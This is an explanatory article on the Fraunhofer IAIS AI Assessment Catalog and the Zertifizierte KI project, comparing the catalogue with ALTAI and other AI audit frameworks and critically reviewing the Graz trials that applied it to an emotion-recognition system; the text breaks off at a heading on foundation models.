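# Zertifizierte KI and the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalog: reception, criticism and influence on AI auditing

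## What are Zertifizierte KI and the AI Assessment Catalog?

Zertifizierte KI (German for "Certified AI") is a research project that develops ways to test artificial intelligence systems so that independent bodies may one day certify them. The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (Fraunhofer IAIS), an applied research institute near Bonn, leads the project, and the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia funds it. The project's best-known instrument is the AI Assessment Catalog (KI-Prüfkatalog), a guideline of more than 160 pages for developing machine-learning applications and assessing whether they are trustworthy.

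AI has a separate catalogue because machine learning has to be tested differently from conventional software. A conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote, while a machine-learning model derives its behaviour from data. Testers can usually break a conventional program into small units, test each one and combine the results. In *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, Maximilian Poretschkin points out that they usually cannot do this with a neural network and have to test it as a whole, often against a practically unlimited range of possible inputs. Poretschkin, a physicist at Fraunhofer IAIS, heads the project's consortium and is the first-named author of the catalogue.

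### The project and its partners

The project began in March 2021 and was due to end in February 2026, but has been extended to December 2026, according to DIN's *Certified AI*. DIN, Germany's national standards body, is a project partner. It runs "user circles" in which companies and other interested parties discuss results and try them on real cases, and it is meant to bring suitable results into European and international standards.

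Three universities take part. Cologne contributes a chair of criminal law and legal philosophy, Bonn contributes computer scientists and a chair of philosophy, and RWTH Aachen contributes a chair for innovation and strategy. The associated partners include the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which is the German government's cybersecurity authority, and about 25 organisations from fields such as telecommunications, finance, chemicals and trade.

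The BSI's involvement began with a cooperation agreement it signed with Fraunhofer IAIS in November 2020. The institute's *Künstliche Intelligenz sicher und vertrauenswürdig gestalten* (2020), the press release on the signing, presents Zertifizierte KI as the first large project under that agreement. Companies were to say what kinds of tests they needed, help set the criteria and carry out pilot assessments.

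Fraunhofer IAIS also runs KI.NRW, the state's AI competence platform, under whose name the project operates. On its web page *AI Assessment Catalog*, the institute offers the catalogue for free and invites companies to book a consultation about having their own systems assessed. It therefore has a commercial interest in praising the catalogue.

### From white paper to catalogue

The catalogue is older than the project. *Vertrauenswürdiger Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2019), by Cremers, Englander and eleven colleagues from computer science, philosophy and law, set out the basis for an AI certification that accredited examiners could carry out. The certificate was meant to cover ethical and legal conduct as well as technical reliability, and to let buyers compare applications from different providers. The paper named six areas for examiners to assess, building on the recommendations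 of an expert group appointed by the European Commission.

These areas became the catalogue's six "dimensions" of trustworthiness: reliability, transparency, fairness, data protection, safety and security, and lastly autonomy and control.

Cremers and colleagues were already preparing a catalogue, and planned to publish a first version and certify the first applications in early 2020. The German edition, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Leitfaden zur Gestaltung vertrauenswürdiger Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2021), came out in July 2021, over a year late and four months into the new project. The English edition followed in January 2023. Because it is a translation, it largely reflects the techniques of mid-2021, and its discussion of the EU's AI Act relies on the Commission's draft of April 2021 rather than the final law.

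### Assessment, audit, certification

Self-assessment, audit and certification mean different things. In a self-assessment, the organisation that builds or runs a system checks it against a list of criteria. In an audit, someone examines the system or the organisation against set criteria and reports the findings. The term "audit" is most meaningful when the auditor is independent. Certification adds a formal statement, usually from an independent body, that a product or organisation meets a given standard. An audit does not have to lead to certification. Poretschkin notes that an independent evaluation can result in a report, a quality seal or a certificate.

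Under the AI Act, a conformity assessment is the procedure by which the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most kinds of high-risk system, the provider may carry out the procedure alone, so a company can complete it without holding a certificate in the ordinary sense. *Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher\*innen?* (Baeva, Brunner and colleagues, 2023), a white paper that Poretschkin co-wrote, describes voluntary certificates as signals to consumers that a product is good and safe. To earn one, a product must either meet requirements that someone can check or be backed by a structured process with effective quality assurance.

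Examiners also have to decide whether to test processes or products. A process test examines how an organisation develops and operates its AI, on the assumption that good processes produce good applications. A product test checks whether a particular application works as promised and whether its developers have dealt with the serious risks. For example, a bank with exemplary rules for reviewing its models may still run one that treats some applicants unfairly, and a product test would examine that model directly.

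The catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), is mainly a tool for testing products. It is written for developers who want to build trustworthy applications and for assessors who examine them, so it can be used for both self-assessment and audits. Developers can also use it to prepare for conformity assessment, because it covers most of the technical documentation that the draft AI Act required. It includes some requirements for processes because an application may change after the assessment. Before launch, the assessor mainly judges whether the planned processes would be sufficient if implemented, so an application can pass before it goes into operation. Only an assessment during operation should also establish that the processes exist and work.

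The catalogue does not contain a certification scheme, meaning rules on who may issue a certificate and how long it stays valid. Despite its name, the project appears never to have issued a certificate. In the foreword to the catalogue, Andreas Pinkwart, the state's economics minister until 2022, reported successful pilot assessments with companies but described certification by independent bodies as something for the future. Fraunhofer IAIS's *»Scaling AI Assessments«* (2024), an invitation to a symposium, lists the project's work as test criteria, prototype testing tools and user circles. In Fraunhofer IAIS's *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025), which announces a new department for AI assessments, Poretschkin said that the institute had examined a large number of applications against its criteria. The announcement does not mention a certificate.

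The closest thing to a label comes from MISSION KI, a separate federally funded initiative. Fraunhofer IAIS (2023) described the initiative's plan for a voluntary quality seal. VDE (2025), the German association for electrical engineering, presented a voluntary quality standard for low-risk applications that it had developed with Fraunhofer IAIS and others.

### How an assessment works

An assessment has two phases. In the first, the developer or assessor translates broad values such as fairness into criteria that fit the application. In the second, they use evidence to reach a verdict and produce a "safeguarding argumentation", a written case, backed by that evidence, that the application's risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. Engineers in safety-critical industries make similar cases for their systems.

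An outside assessor first receives an "AI profile", a short description of what the application does, its inputs and outputs, where it will run, and how much people supervise it. The assessor also needs to know where the application ends. The "AI component" consists of the machine-learning model at the application's centre and the steps that prepare the model's inputs and process its outputs. The "embedding" is the surrounding software and hardware that the component needs to function. In a self-driving car, the application under assessment includes a module that checks the pedestrian detector's outputs for consistency, but not the software that plans the route.

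In the protection requirements analysis, the assessor considers how much damage a failure could do in each of the six dimensions and rates the need for protection as low, medium or high. Poretschkin and colleagues took this step from IT-Grundschutz, the BSI's method for securing ordinary IT systems. A dimension rated low needs no further assessment. For example, an industrial application that processes no personal data and has no significant effect on people needs no fairness assessment. Reliability can never be rated low. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that if it did not matter whether an application's outputs were right, a generator of random answers could replace it.

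**Risk analysis and objectives.** The remaining dimensions are divided into risk areas, 19 in all. Reliability alone has five, including performance on ordinary inputs, robustness to corrupted or manipulated inputs, and the handling of inputs the system wasn't designed for. For each area, the assessor works out what could go wrong in this application and how bad it would be. More mistakes are acceptable in software that suggests how to complete a handwritten word than in software that verifies signatures on contracts. The catalogue lists typical risks, but developers and assessors are responsible for finding any it omits. They then set objectives, which state the conditions under which the remaining risk would be acceptable.

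**Criteria.** The next step is to set criteria, in numbers where possible, for deciding whether the application has met its objectives. The catalogue offers accepted metrics but no universal pass marks, because any single threshold would be too lax for some uses or needlessly strict for others. Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the German Standardization Roadmap on AI, a document on the standards that AI still needs. The BLEU score rates a machine translation by how closely it matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for translating social media posts and at least 45 for translating medical letters, so a system that scores 40 is good enough for the posts but not for the letters.

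Unlike translation, which has an established metric, fairness has many metrics based on different ideas of fair treatment, so the assessor has to choose the metric as well as the threshold. Developers and assessors must justify both choices for the specific application. They may use purely qualitative criteria where no quantitative measure is suitable.

This flexibility makes it harder to compare assessments of different systems, which is one of the project's aims. Two applications that have each met their own criteria are not automatically comparable, so a reader of the results also has to look at the reasons behind the thresholds.

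**Measures.** The second phase begins with the measures developers have taken to reduce the risks. The catalogue sorts measures by where they apply: the data, the AI component, the embedding, or the operation of the finished application. Each requires a particular kind of proof, which may be documentation, a test report, a process description, or a combination of these. For example, developers can make a model harder to copy by showing users only the most likely answer, which is normally all they need. The full list of probabilities behind that answer would help an attacker reconstruct the model. Developers don't have to adopt every measure in the catalogue and may add others, as long as the measures together are enough.

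For proof, an assessor may either rely on the developer's documentation and test results, after checking that they are plausible, complete and appropriate, or run independent tests. Poretschkin and colleagues say that independent tests give a higher level of assurance, but leave the choice open. Two assessments that follow the catalogue can therefore differ a good deal in how thoroughly anyone has looked for faults.

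To assess each dimension, the assessor compares the evidence with the criteria for each risk area. Unmet criteria are recorded but do not automatically mean failure. The assessor then collects the gaps across the whole dimension and rates the remaining risks as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable.

The last step weighs the dimensions against each other, because they can conflict. For example, an application that judges whether bank customers are creditworthy usually makes more accurate predictions when it has more information about each customer, but data protection and fairness are both reasons to leave some of that information out. The most accurate model may also be one that even experts cannot interpret, in which case the bank might reasonably accept a somewhat less accurate model that they can interpret.

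An application cannot receive a positive verdict if it has an unacceptable risk in any dimension with a medium or high need for protection. If the remaining risks are negligible in all of those dimensions, it counts as trustworthy. In all other cases, the assessor has to ask why the remaining risks are there. The application can still pass if its developers show convincingly that they could hardly avoid those risks without creating others elsewhere, and if they justify the priorities they chose. They cannot justify a risk that remains only because they neglected to reduce it.

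So the outcome depends heavily on the quality of the argument and the competence of the person judging it. Poretschkin and colleagues also call for an authority inside the organisation to confirm the outcome and take responsibility for the remaining risks.

### What the catalogue leaves out

The catalogue's scope is fairly narrow. It covers only applications based on machine learning, including older techniques such as decision trees as well as neural networks. It normally assumes that an application has a single AI component. If there are several, an assessor can examine each one separately, but the catalogue offers no method for examining how they interact, such as when one model's output feeds another.

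Code quality and hardware security are also outside the catalogue's scope, as are dangers that come from the embedding or that exist even when the application works without error. The catalogue leaves these to existing standards for conventional IT, which it is meant to supplement, not replace. An application can therefore pass the whole assessment and still run on badly written code or insecure hardware, unless someone has checked those separately.

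## How does the catalogue differ from ALTAI and other audit frameworks?

ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, is a list of questions that organisations can use to assess their own AI systems. It comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose recommendations also shaped the catalogue's six dimensions. The European Commission set up the group in June 2018, with 52 members from civil society, universities and industry. The group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 named seven requirements for trustworthy AI and included an early version of the list.

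More than 350 stakeholders took part in a trial of the early version of ALTAI, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The High-Level Expert Group on AI then shortened the list, removed overlaps and separated legal obligations from recommendations, as it explains in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. It presented the final version in July 2020.

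Using ALTAI is voluntary, and organisations can add or skip questions to suit their sector. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, noted that the list had no certification scheme around it when it came out. The expert group's instructions, *How to complete ALTAI*, recommend a team that includes developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system.

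*Evaluation methods and frameworks* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the Austrian research centre Know Center and the testing company SGS, counts 135 yes-or-no questions in ALTAI. A few of these are open questions, such as one about which environmental impacts the organisation expects. The online version turns the answers into recommendations and a chart of how well the organisation thinks it meets each requirement. Only the organisation sees the results, and the expert group that wrote ALTAI does not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the requirements.

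### Seven requirements, six dimensions

Five of ALTAI's seven requirements have a clear counterpart in the catalogue. The other two do not have a dimension of their own.

| ALTAI requirement | Dimension in the catalogue | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Autonomy and control | Few differences in subject |
| Technical robustness and safety | Reliability; safety and security | Reliability mostly concerns the model, while safety and security mostly concerns the software and hardware around it |
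| Privacy and data governance | Data protection | The catalogue also covers trade secrets |
| Transparency | Transparency | The catalogue adds auditability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | The catalogue has no separate risk area for accessibility or for consulting the people affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | ALTAI covers energy use, jobs and democracy |
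| Accountability | None | Parts of it appear elsewhere in the catalogue |

The catalogue's most important omission is societal and environmental well-being. ALTAI includes questions about carbon emissions, whether a system could erode workers' skills, and harm to democracy. An application could pass the catalogue's assessment even if training it had used an enormous amount of electricity. This omission follows from the catalogue's narrow scope, but it gives "trustworthy" a narrower meaning than in the expert group's guidelines. Scher and colleagues merged the headings of seven frameworks into one list, which consisted of the catalogue's six dimensions plus environmental and societal impact.

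Accountability is less of a gap, because the catalogue covers one part of it, auditability, which means whether outsiders can examine how a system was built and what it has done. The catalogue lists this as a risk area under transparency, and developers have to show that they have documented the system's development and operation well enough. ALTAI's accountability section also deals with conflicts between requirements, which the catalogue addresses in its final step. But ALTAI includes a question about redress for people harmed by a system, and none of the catalogue's 19 risk areas is specifically about redress.

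### An example: unequal errors in a hiring tool

Suppose a company uses a machine-learning tool to decide which job applicants to interview. The company tests it on 200 women and 200 men whom its recruiters consider suitable. The tool rejects 60 of the women and 30 of the men.

If the company uses ALTAI, its team will find several relevant questions in the section on fairness, which appears in *Accountability*, an online copy of part of the list. They cover whether the company tested the tool for specific groups, whether it considered other definitions of fairness and consulted the affected communities before choosing one, whether it uses metrics to test its definition, and whether people can report bias. These are sensible questions, and a team that had never considered them might discover the problem by answering them. But a company that already knew about the unequal errors could truthfully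 answer yes to all of them without writing down how large the difference was or saying whether it was acceptable.

An assessor using the catalogue begins by rating the need for protection. Fairness would probably rate high here, because a high rating covers decisions with wide-ranging effects on people's personal rights. The developers then identify the groups that the tool could disadvantage, starting with characteristics listed in Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, such as gender, age and ethnic origin. They also have to explain which differences in treatment are justified. Rejecting people because they lack a necessary qualification might be justified, but rejecting them for their gender would not be. The objective is to prevent unjustified disadvantages for the identified groups.

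To turn this objective into a criterion, the developers choose a formal definition of fairness. Poretschkin and colleagues list 19 of them. One that suits this problem is "equal opportunity", which requires the tool to wrongly reject suitable applicants at the same rate in each group. The metric is the absolute difference between the two rates:

|60/200 − 30/200| = |0.30 − 0.15| = 0.15

The developers also have to set and justify a target range. If they had set a maximum difference of 0.05, the tool would clearly fail the criterion. They must either choose a second metric for bias in the training data or explain why they are not examining the data more closely.

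A different definition of fairness can lead to a different result. For example, suppose a larger share of the men who apply are suitable than of the women. A reasonably accurate tool that makes each kind of error equally often for men and women will then invite a larger share of the men. It would satisfy a definition based on error rates but fail one based on equal invitation rates. The catalogue requires developers to document how they have dealt with any such conflict.

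To make the model fairer, developers can then give some training examples more weight, such as successful applications from women. They can build fairness into the loss function, the formula that a model minimises during training, or adjust the model's results afterwards. If they do none of these, they have to explain why. They also have to test the model on data it has not seen, and then test the whole application, since the software that turns scores into a shortlist could introduce its own bias.

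The evidence consists of documentation, test reports that cover the data and the results, and a process for monitoring the tool's decisions in use. The assessor would record the difference of 0.15 as an unmet criterion and consider it in the fairness verdict.

### Breadth, cost and evidence

ALTAI is broader than the catalogue and takes much less work, since a team can complete it without running any tests. It also involves people whom a technical assessment might overlook. The catalogue's fairness chapter, for example, does not require developers to consult the people affected, who may know better than the developers which errors matter.

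ALTAI's weakness is the evidence it collects. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on AI ethics assurance, criticises ALTAI's questions as mostly simple yes-or-no checks with no further detail or suggestions. This is a fair description of most of the questions, although the online tool gives recommendations in response to some answers.

In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg and Bronson (2021) applied ALTAI to a driver-assistance system still in development. They found most of it applicable, but could disregard some of the questions about human agency and transparency. They concluded that the supplier of one such system could not deal with the larger societal and environmental questions alone. They recommended versions for different industries and stages of development, and fewer repeated questions. This was a single case study, but it suggests that some of ALTAI's extra breadth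 is of little use to a company that makes one component.

The catalogue produces evidence that someone else can check, but using it takes more expertise and data than ALTAI does. In the hiring example, the company would need people who understand fairness metrics and test data that includes applicants' gender. It would also need to know which applicants were suitable, and companies rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed. A company can use both, starting with ALTAI to identify which issues matter and then using the catalogue to examine the technical ones.

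### Other audit frameworks

Several other frameworks are also meant for assessing AI, but they differ in who uses them and in what comes out at the end.

The BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) covers machine-learning services that run in the cloud. It extends C5, the agency's catalogue of minimum security requirements for all cloud services. The audit firm KPMG says a provider needs a valid C5 attestation before it can undergo an AIC4 audit. Independent auditors check the service against a baseline, and customers can then use the result in their own risk analysis, according to the BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*.

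Poretschkin and colleagues argue that AIC4 does not specify its requirements for AI risks or explain how to tell whether a particular system meets them. Their own catalogue helps much more with assessing a particular system, because it suggests metrics and states what kind of proof each measure needs. It does less to specify the requirements, since it also leaves the thresholds to developers and assessors. The BSI has since published catalogues for finance and public administration. The consultancy usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* says the finance catalogue turns the AI Act's abstract requirements into test criteria and combines questions about processes with technical tests.

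The AI Ethics Impact Group designed its 2020 framework to give consumers something like the energy label on a fridge. The method breaks down values such as privacy and justice into criteria, indicators and things an assessor can observe, then works back up from the observations to a rating. Poretschkin and colleagues object that, although this shows end users important qualities, it does not closely analyse the application from a computer science perspective.

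VDE SPEC 90012, published by the electrical engineering association VDE in 2022, uses the same kind of method. It rates each aspect of a system from A (best) to G (worst) and combines the results into an overall rating. Companies and public bodies can use the ratings to compare products or to specify what they want from a supplier. The specification sets no minimum standard, so a system rated F has not failed. An assessment with the catalogue, however, ends in a verdict, which can be that the application has failed.

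TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, published an audit catalogue in 2021 for low-risk applications, such as software that processes non-critical documents. Scher and colleagues report that it has about 200 requirements but that the details of its method are not public. An outsider therefore cannot tell exactly what an application must do to pass. The Fraunhofer catalogue, by contrast, is free for anyone to read and criticise, although a particular assessment may be confidential.

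capAI (2022) is a procedure for showing that a system conforms to the EU's AI Act. By Scher and colleagues' account, it produces three documents: an internal review protocol, a summary datasheet about how the system measures up to the legal requirements, and an external scorecard for stakeholders. It is closer than the catalogue to a compliance exercise, and it separates what a company keeps for itself from what it tells the public.

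In 2020, the supreme audit institutions of five countries, including Germany and the United Kingdom, published their own catalogue, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, to help public auditors examine algorithms that government bodies use.

### What counts as transparent?

Frameworks can use the same word in different senses. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compares how seven documents treat transparency: the expert group's 2019 guidelines, the AI Act, VDE SPEC 90012, the Fraunhofer catalogue, an OECD classification framework, and the technical standards ISO/IEC 22989 and IEEE 7000.

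The researchers drew up 24 questions, such as whether a document defines transparency and whether it links transparency to training data. They answered each question "yes", "no" or "unclear" for every document. At least two of them analysed each document, and a larger group settled disagreements. If the group could not fully agree, the answer was "unclear".

They found that the definition of transparency was unclear or missing in three of the seven documents (the Fraunhofer catalogue, the OECD framework and VDE SPEC 90012). No two documents had fully compatible ideas of transparency. All seven accepted that different audiences need different information, but only the AI Act and VDE SPEC 90012 specifically addressed what regulators and public authorities need.

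The criticism of the catalogue is justified but limited. Poretschkin and colleagues call transparency an "umbrella term" for traceability, reproducibility and explainability, which is more of a list than a definition. But they divide transparency into separate risk areas for users, experts and auditors, which gives assessors enough detail to work with. The vagueness matters more when comparing results across frameworks, because a system could count as transparent under one and fall short under another.

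Maximilian Poretschkin and Anna Schmitz of Fraunhofer IAIS, two of the four editors of the volume containing the study, co-wrote the catalogue. One of the study's seven authors works at another Fraunhofer institute. These ties are less of a concern because the study does not praise the catalogue's definition.

### Combining risks into one verdict

Every framework that covers several kinds of risk has to address how they combine. *A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (Schmitz, Mock and colleagues, 2024) examines how twelve frameworks from around the world, including the catalogue, do this. Four of the paper's five authors also wrote the catalogue, whose title page lists three of them at Fraunhofer IAIS and the fourth, Armin Cremers, at the University of Bonn.

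They looked at how each framework defines risk, whether it accounts for the application's context, how far it quantifies risks, and what guidance it gives on combining them. A few frameworks give exact rules for combining risks. Some take the highest score, one takes the average, and another adds and subtracts sets of scores.

The choice between taking the highest score and taking the average can change the verdict. Suppose an application scores 1 for reliability risk, 1 for transparency risk and 4 for fairness risk, where 4 is the worst possible score. Taking the highest score gives it a 4, while taking the average gives it a 2. Averaging hides a serious fairness problem behind good results elsewhere. Taking the highest score keeps the problem visible, but leaves no room to accept a risk in one area for the sake of a greater benefit in another.

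None of these rules adjusted the weight of each risk to suit the application. The frameworks that did allow for context gave only general guidance on how to reach an overall verdict. Schmitz and colleagues place VDE SPEC 90012 and the catalogue near opposite ends of this range. VDE SPEC 90012 uses fixed scores and rules, which make results easier to compare and keep the effort reasonable but barely reflect what the application is for. The catalogue's protection requirements analysis gives more weight to the dimensions that matter most in each case, but it does not produce a formula. Schmitz and colleagues, who helped write the catalogue, acknowledge that approaches like it take a lot of effort for each application and depend more on the assessor's interpretation.

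Schmitz and colleagues propose that experts in a field such as medicine or hiring agree in advance how much each dimension should count for a typical use, and that assessors justify any departure from this. Technical researchers would meanwhile develop standard lists of faults and tests for different types of model. The paper suggests the catalogue's risk areas as a possible starting point for those lists, which would benefit the institute that wrote the catalogue. But agreeing the weights in advance would address a weakness in the catalogue, which leaves each assessor of a hiring tool to decide from scratch how much fairness matters.

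The proposal is harder to apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because they have no single intended use on which to base the weights. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that these models need new assessment standards that do not depend on a particular application. Tests of a model's general capabilities can form part of an assessment, but whether a weakness causes harm still depends on where the model is used.

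## Can a catalogue of questions show that a learning system is trustworthy?

An assessor can use a catalogue to decide what to look for, but whether the verdict deserves trust depends on the evidence behind it and on how long that evidence stays accurate. Three researchers in Graz, Austria, none of whom worked for Fraunhofer, tested this by applying the Fraunhofer catalogue twice to the same emotion-recognition system. Gregor Autischer studied at Graz University of Technology, and Kerstin Waxnegger and Dominik Kowald worked at the Know Center.

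### An emotion recogniser without developers

For the first trial, described in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) assessed part of RIOT, an installation by the artist Karen Palmer. Visitors watch a film about a riot while a webcam captures their faces. A machine-learning model classifies each expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues. The model came from EmoPy, an unmaintained open-source toolkit. The researchers chose it partly because the AI Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk.

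They worked from the published code, articles and videos, and EmoPy's former lead developer answered some questions. Where information was missing, they made assumptions, including about which of EmoPy's models the installation used. They rated the need for protection as low for transparency and for safety and security, and as medium for the other four dimensions. To keep the work manageable, they examined only reliability and fairness.

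They judged that reliability could be certified with better testing and documentation. Fairness would need significant further work before it could be certified, because EmoPy's developers had not defined which groups the system might disadvantage or how to measure this. In *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, a shorter workshop paper on the same trial, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) explain that they therefore applied no quantitative fairness metric. The trial showed that nobody had checked the system for discrimination, but it did not establish whether the system discriminated.

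Autischer and colleagues found the catalogue thorough, and they especially liked its overview of an application's life cycle and the way it separates the model from the software around it. But it took a long time to complete. Some questions were almost duplicates, questions about data were scattered across several chapters, and the catalogue gave little guidance on how to answer its questions. They also found that it concentrates on documents and never deals directly with code, which makes it nearly impossible to use for a project that consists only of code. In the workshop paper, they suggest adding technical checkpoints.

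The complaint about documents stems partly from the researchers' choice of system. The catalogue does call for test reports, but the system had no active development team whom the researchers could ask for new test results or improvements. Their other complaints are harder to attribute to that choice, since a company with a full team would face the same repeated questions.

### The rebuilt system

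For the second trial in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt EmoPy's model so that they could change it. They treated this copy, the "baseline", as equivalent to the original, although they acknowledge that the two may not always behave identically. They then used the gaps from the first trial as a list of things to fix.

The baseline's training images had no labels for people's age, gender or race, so the researchers added them using FairFace, a tool that estimates these characteristics from a photograph. They added a third collection of faces and designed a larger network, which they also trained on images altered to simulate poor lighting, head coverings and hair across the face. Finally, they went through the catalogue's questions on reliability and fairness again.

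| | Baseline | Improved model | Guessing evenly among four emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% | 25% |
| Confidence | about 27% | 78.7% | 25% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 | 1.386 |

Confidence is the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer. Entropy measures how widely it spreads probability across all the possible answers. If *p* is the probability of each answer, the formula is

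H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

A model that cannot distinguish between the four emotions gives each a probability of 1/4, so its entropy is −4 × ¼ × ln ¼ = ln 4, or about 1.386, the highest value possible with four answers. A model that gives one answer a probability of 1 has an entropy of 0.

The baseline was therefore almost undecided about the faces it classified. Its accuracy did not show this, because accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest probability. If the model sees an angry face and gives anger 27%, fear 25%, calm 24% and surprise 24%, its answer counts as correct, just as it would if anger had received 99%. The researchers discovered the problem only when they ran the model themselves, and they concluded that technical tests can reveal faults that documents do not.

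The catalogue could have led an assessor to this problem, but somebody still had to run the model to get the answer. One of the catalogue's reliability risk areas is uncertainty estimation, where developers must decide whether the application needs to report how uncertain its outputs are, and justify leaving this out.

### Did the improved system deserve to pass?

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. They noted that they had assessed their own system and that an independent assessment would add validation. There are several reasons to doubt their conclusion.

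The two accuracy figures were measured on different images. The baseline's 53.88% comes from validation images in two collections, while the improved model's 68.19% comes from test images in an enlarged set with a different mix of emotions. The model probably did improve, but some of the 14-point difference may come from the change of images.

The reliability verdict also depends on a minimum accuracy of 60%, for which the researchers give no source or justification. The improved model would have failed at a threshold of 70%, and the baseline would have passed at 50%. The catalogue itself requires a justification, so leaving it out is a gap in the assessment.

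The rise in confidence also does not show that the model's confidence is a reliable guide to when it is likely to be wrong. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The baseline was right about 54% of the time with a confidence of 27%, which was much too low. The improved model was right about 68% of the time with a confidence of 78.7%, which suggests that it is overconfident by about ten percentage points. This comparison is rough because it assumes that each pair of figures describes the same images. If that assumption holds, the improved model's confidence is closer to its accuracy, but the remaining error is more dangerous because anyone relying on the model would trust too many wrong answers.

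Part of the rise may come from a change in the loss function used for training. The researchers trained the baseline with cosine proximity, which ignores the overall size of the model's outputs and so did not push the four probabilities far apart. They trained the improved model with cross-entropy, which rewards high probabilities for correct answers.

Poretschkin and colleagues warn in the catalogue that neural networks often produce high confidence scores even when they are badly wrong. Developers who use an uncertainty estimate must choose at least one metric for its quality, such as the expected calibration error, which compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. The Graz paper reports confidence and entropy but no calibration metric, so its evidence for reliability is incomplete.

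The fairness verdict is the most doubtful. Accuracy was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men. It was nearly 70% for people labelled Caucasian, 67% for those labelled Asian and 62% for those labelled African-American. These labels came from FairFace, so any errors in them carry over into the results. The researchers call the gaps acceptable but do not say how large a gap would have been unacceptable.

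For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was only 45.61%, more than 20 points below every younger group and well under the 60% minimum for the system as a whole. The researchers say they could not find more training images of older people, and that older people are not the installation's main audience. They add that developers would have to solve the problem before certifying the system for other uses. This is a reasonable argument about how much harm an art installation can do, but it is hard to reconcile with their statement that the gaps were acceptable in every category they tested. The catalogue can permit a remaining gap that results from an unavoidable conflict between dimensions, but a shortage of photographs is not such a conflict.

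The researchers also left out two areas they had rated as medium, data protection and "autonomy and control", because they ran out of time. Under the catalogue's rules, the system therefore has no overall verdict. The trial gives stronger evidence that the catalogue helps developers find and fix faults than that it can certify the resulting system.

### The case against certifying by checklist

Some objections are specific to the Fraunhofer catalogue, while others apply to any attempt to certify AI with a list of criteria. For example, when *E-LENS* criticises simple yes-or-no questions, it is referring to ALTAI, not the Fraunhofer catalogue.

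An assessment's verdict applies only to the version of the system that was assessed. Autischer and colleagues make this point about AI certification in general. Developers can change a system's behaviour by retraining it on new data, so someone has to keep monitoring and re-evaluating it. The way people use a system can also change, even if the model stays the same. The Graz team excused the poor results for older people because few of them were expected to visit the installation. That excuse would no longer hold if a retirement home hosted the installation.

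The Fraunhofer catalogue is flexible about metrics and thresholds, so the people being assessed can influence the test. Much can depend on a single number, such as the 60% minimum. An independent assessor who can reject a threshold would be a safeguard, but the second Graz trial did not have one.

Complete documentation can be mistaken for evidence of safety. Autischer and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its code secret might be able to get certified on documents alone. They see this as a possible advantage of the Fraunhofer catalogue, but it also means that an assessor might never discover a fault like the baseline's near-indecision. Numerical metrics don't remove this risk. The audit institutions of five countries, in their guide to auditing government algorithms, warn against focusing so much on metrics that compliance and fairness suffer. An overall accuracy of 68.19%, for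 example, can hide a problem in the results for people over 70.

Together, these objections are strong. A company could choose its own tests, pass them with a version it is about to replace, and present the documents as proof that its product is safe. A verdict therefore means little without the test results, the reasons for the thresholds and the version number. Checklists can still be useful, since the Graz team would probably not have looked at accuracy by age without one.

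### How the catalogue deals with change

Poretschkin and colleagues anticipated the objection about changing systems and distinguish between two causes. In concept drift, the inputs or the surroundings change until the application no longer meets its requirements. Their example is a face-recognition system trained before the COVID-19 pandemic that later has to recognise people in masks. In model drift, the model keeps learning in operation and gets worse as a result.

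Five of the six dimensions have a risk area called "control of dynamics" to deal with such changes. In the reliability dimension, developers first document whether the application learns during operation, how they check new training data and what kinds of concept drift could occur. They then decide how often to test the application, based on how quickly they expect relevant changes. For a system that detects road users, they might check once a year whether it recognises new types, such as e-scooter riders. They also set thresholds that trigger a new evaluation, possibly with retraining.

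Under the measures for operation, if the model learns from new data, developers test it on both old and new examples, because a neural network can lose earlier abilities as it acquires new ones ("catastrophic forgetting"). They save each version of the model along with its new training data. People, automated systems or both monitor the application for falling performance and changes in its inputs. If the application no longer meets its reliability targets, the operator must tell users and, if necessary, update it or shut it down in a controlled way.

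This is a serious answer to the objection, and an organisation that followed it would notice many problems early. But monitoring is difficult, because measuring accuracy in operation requires knowing the right answers, and the RIOT installation receives no information about what visitors really felt. Without those answers, software can still detect that the faces in front of the camera have changed, but not whether the model still classifies them correctly.

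The plans also need someone to enforce them. An application can pass before launch based on planned processes, and the catalogue does not set an expiry date for the result or require an outside assessor to return. The Graz trials did not follow a system in operation, so they provide no evidence of how well the plans work in practice. The researchers did repeat the assessment after changing the model, which shows that reassessment is possible, but they had to go through the questions again for both dimensions.

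### Applications built on foundation models

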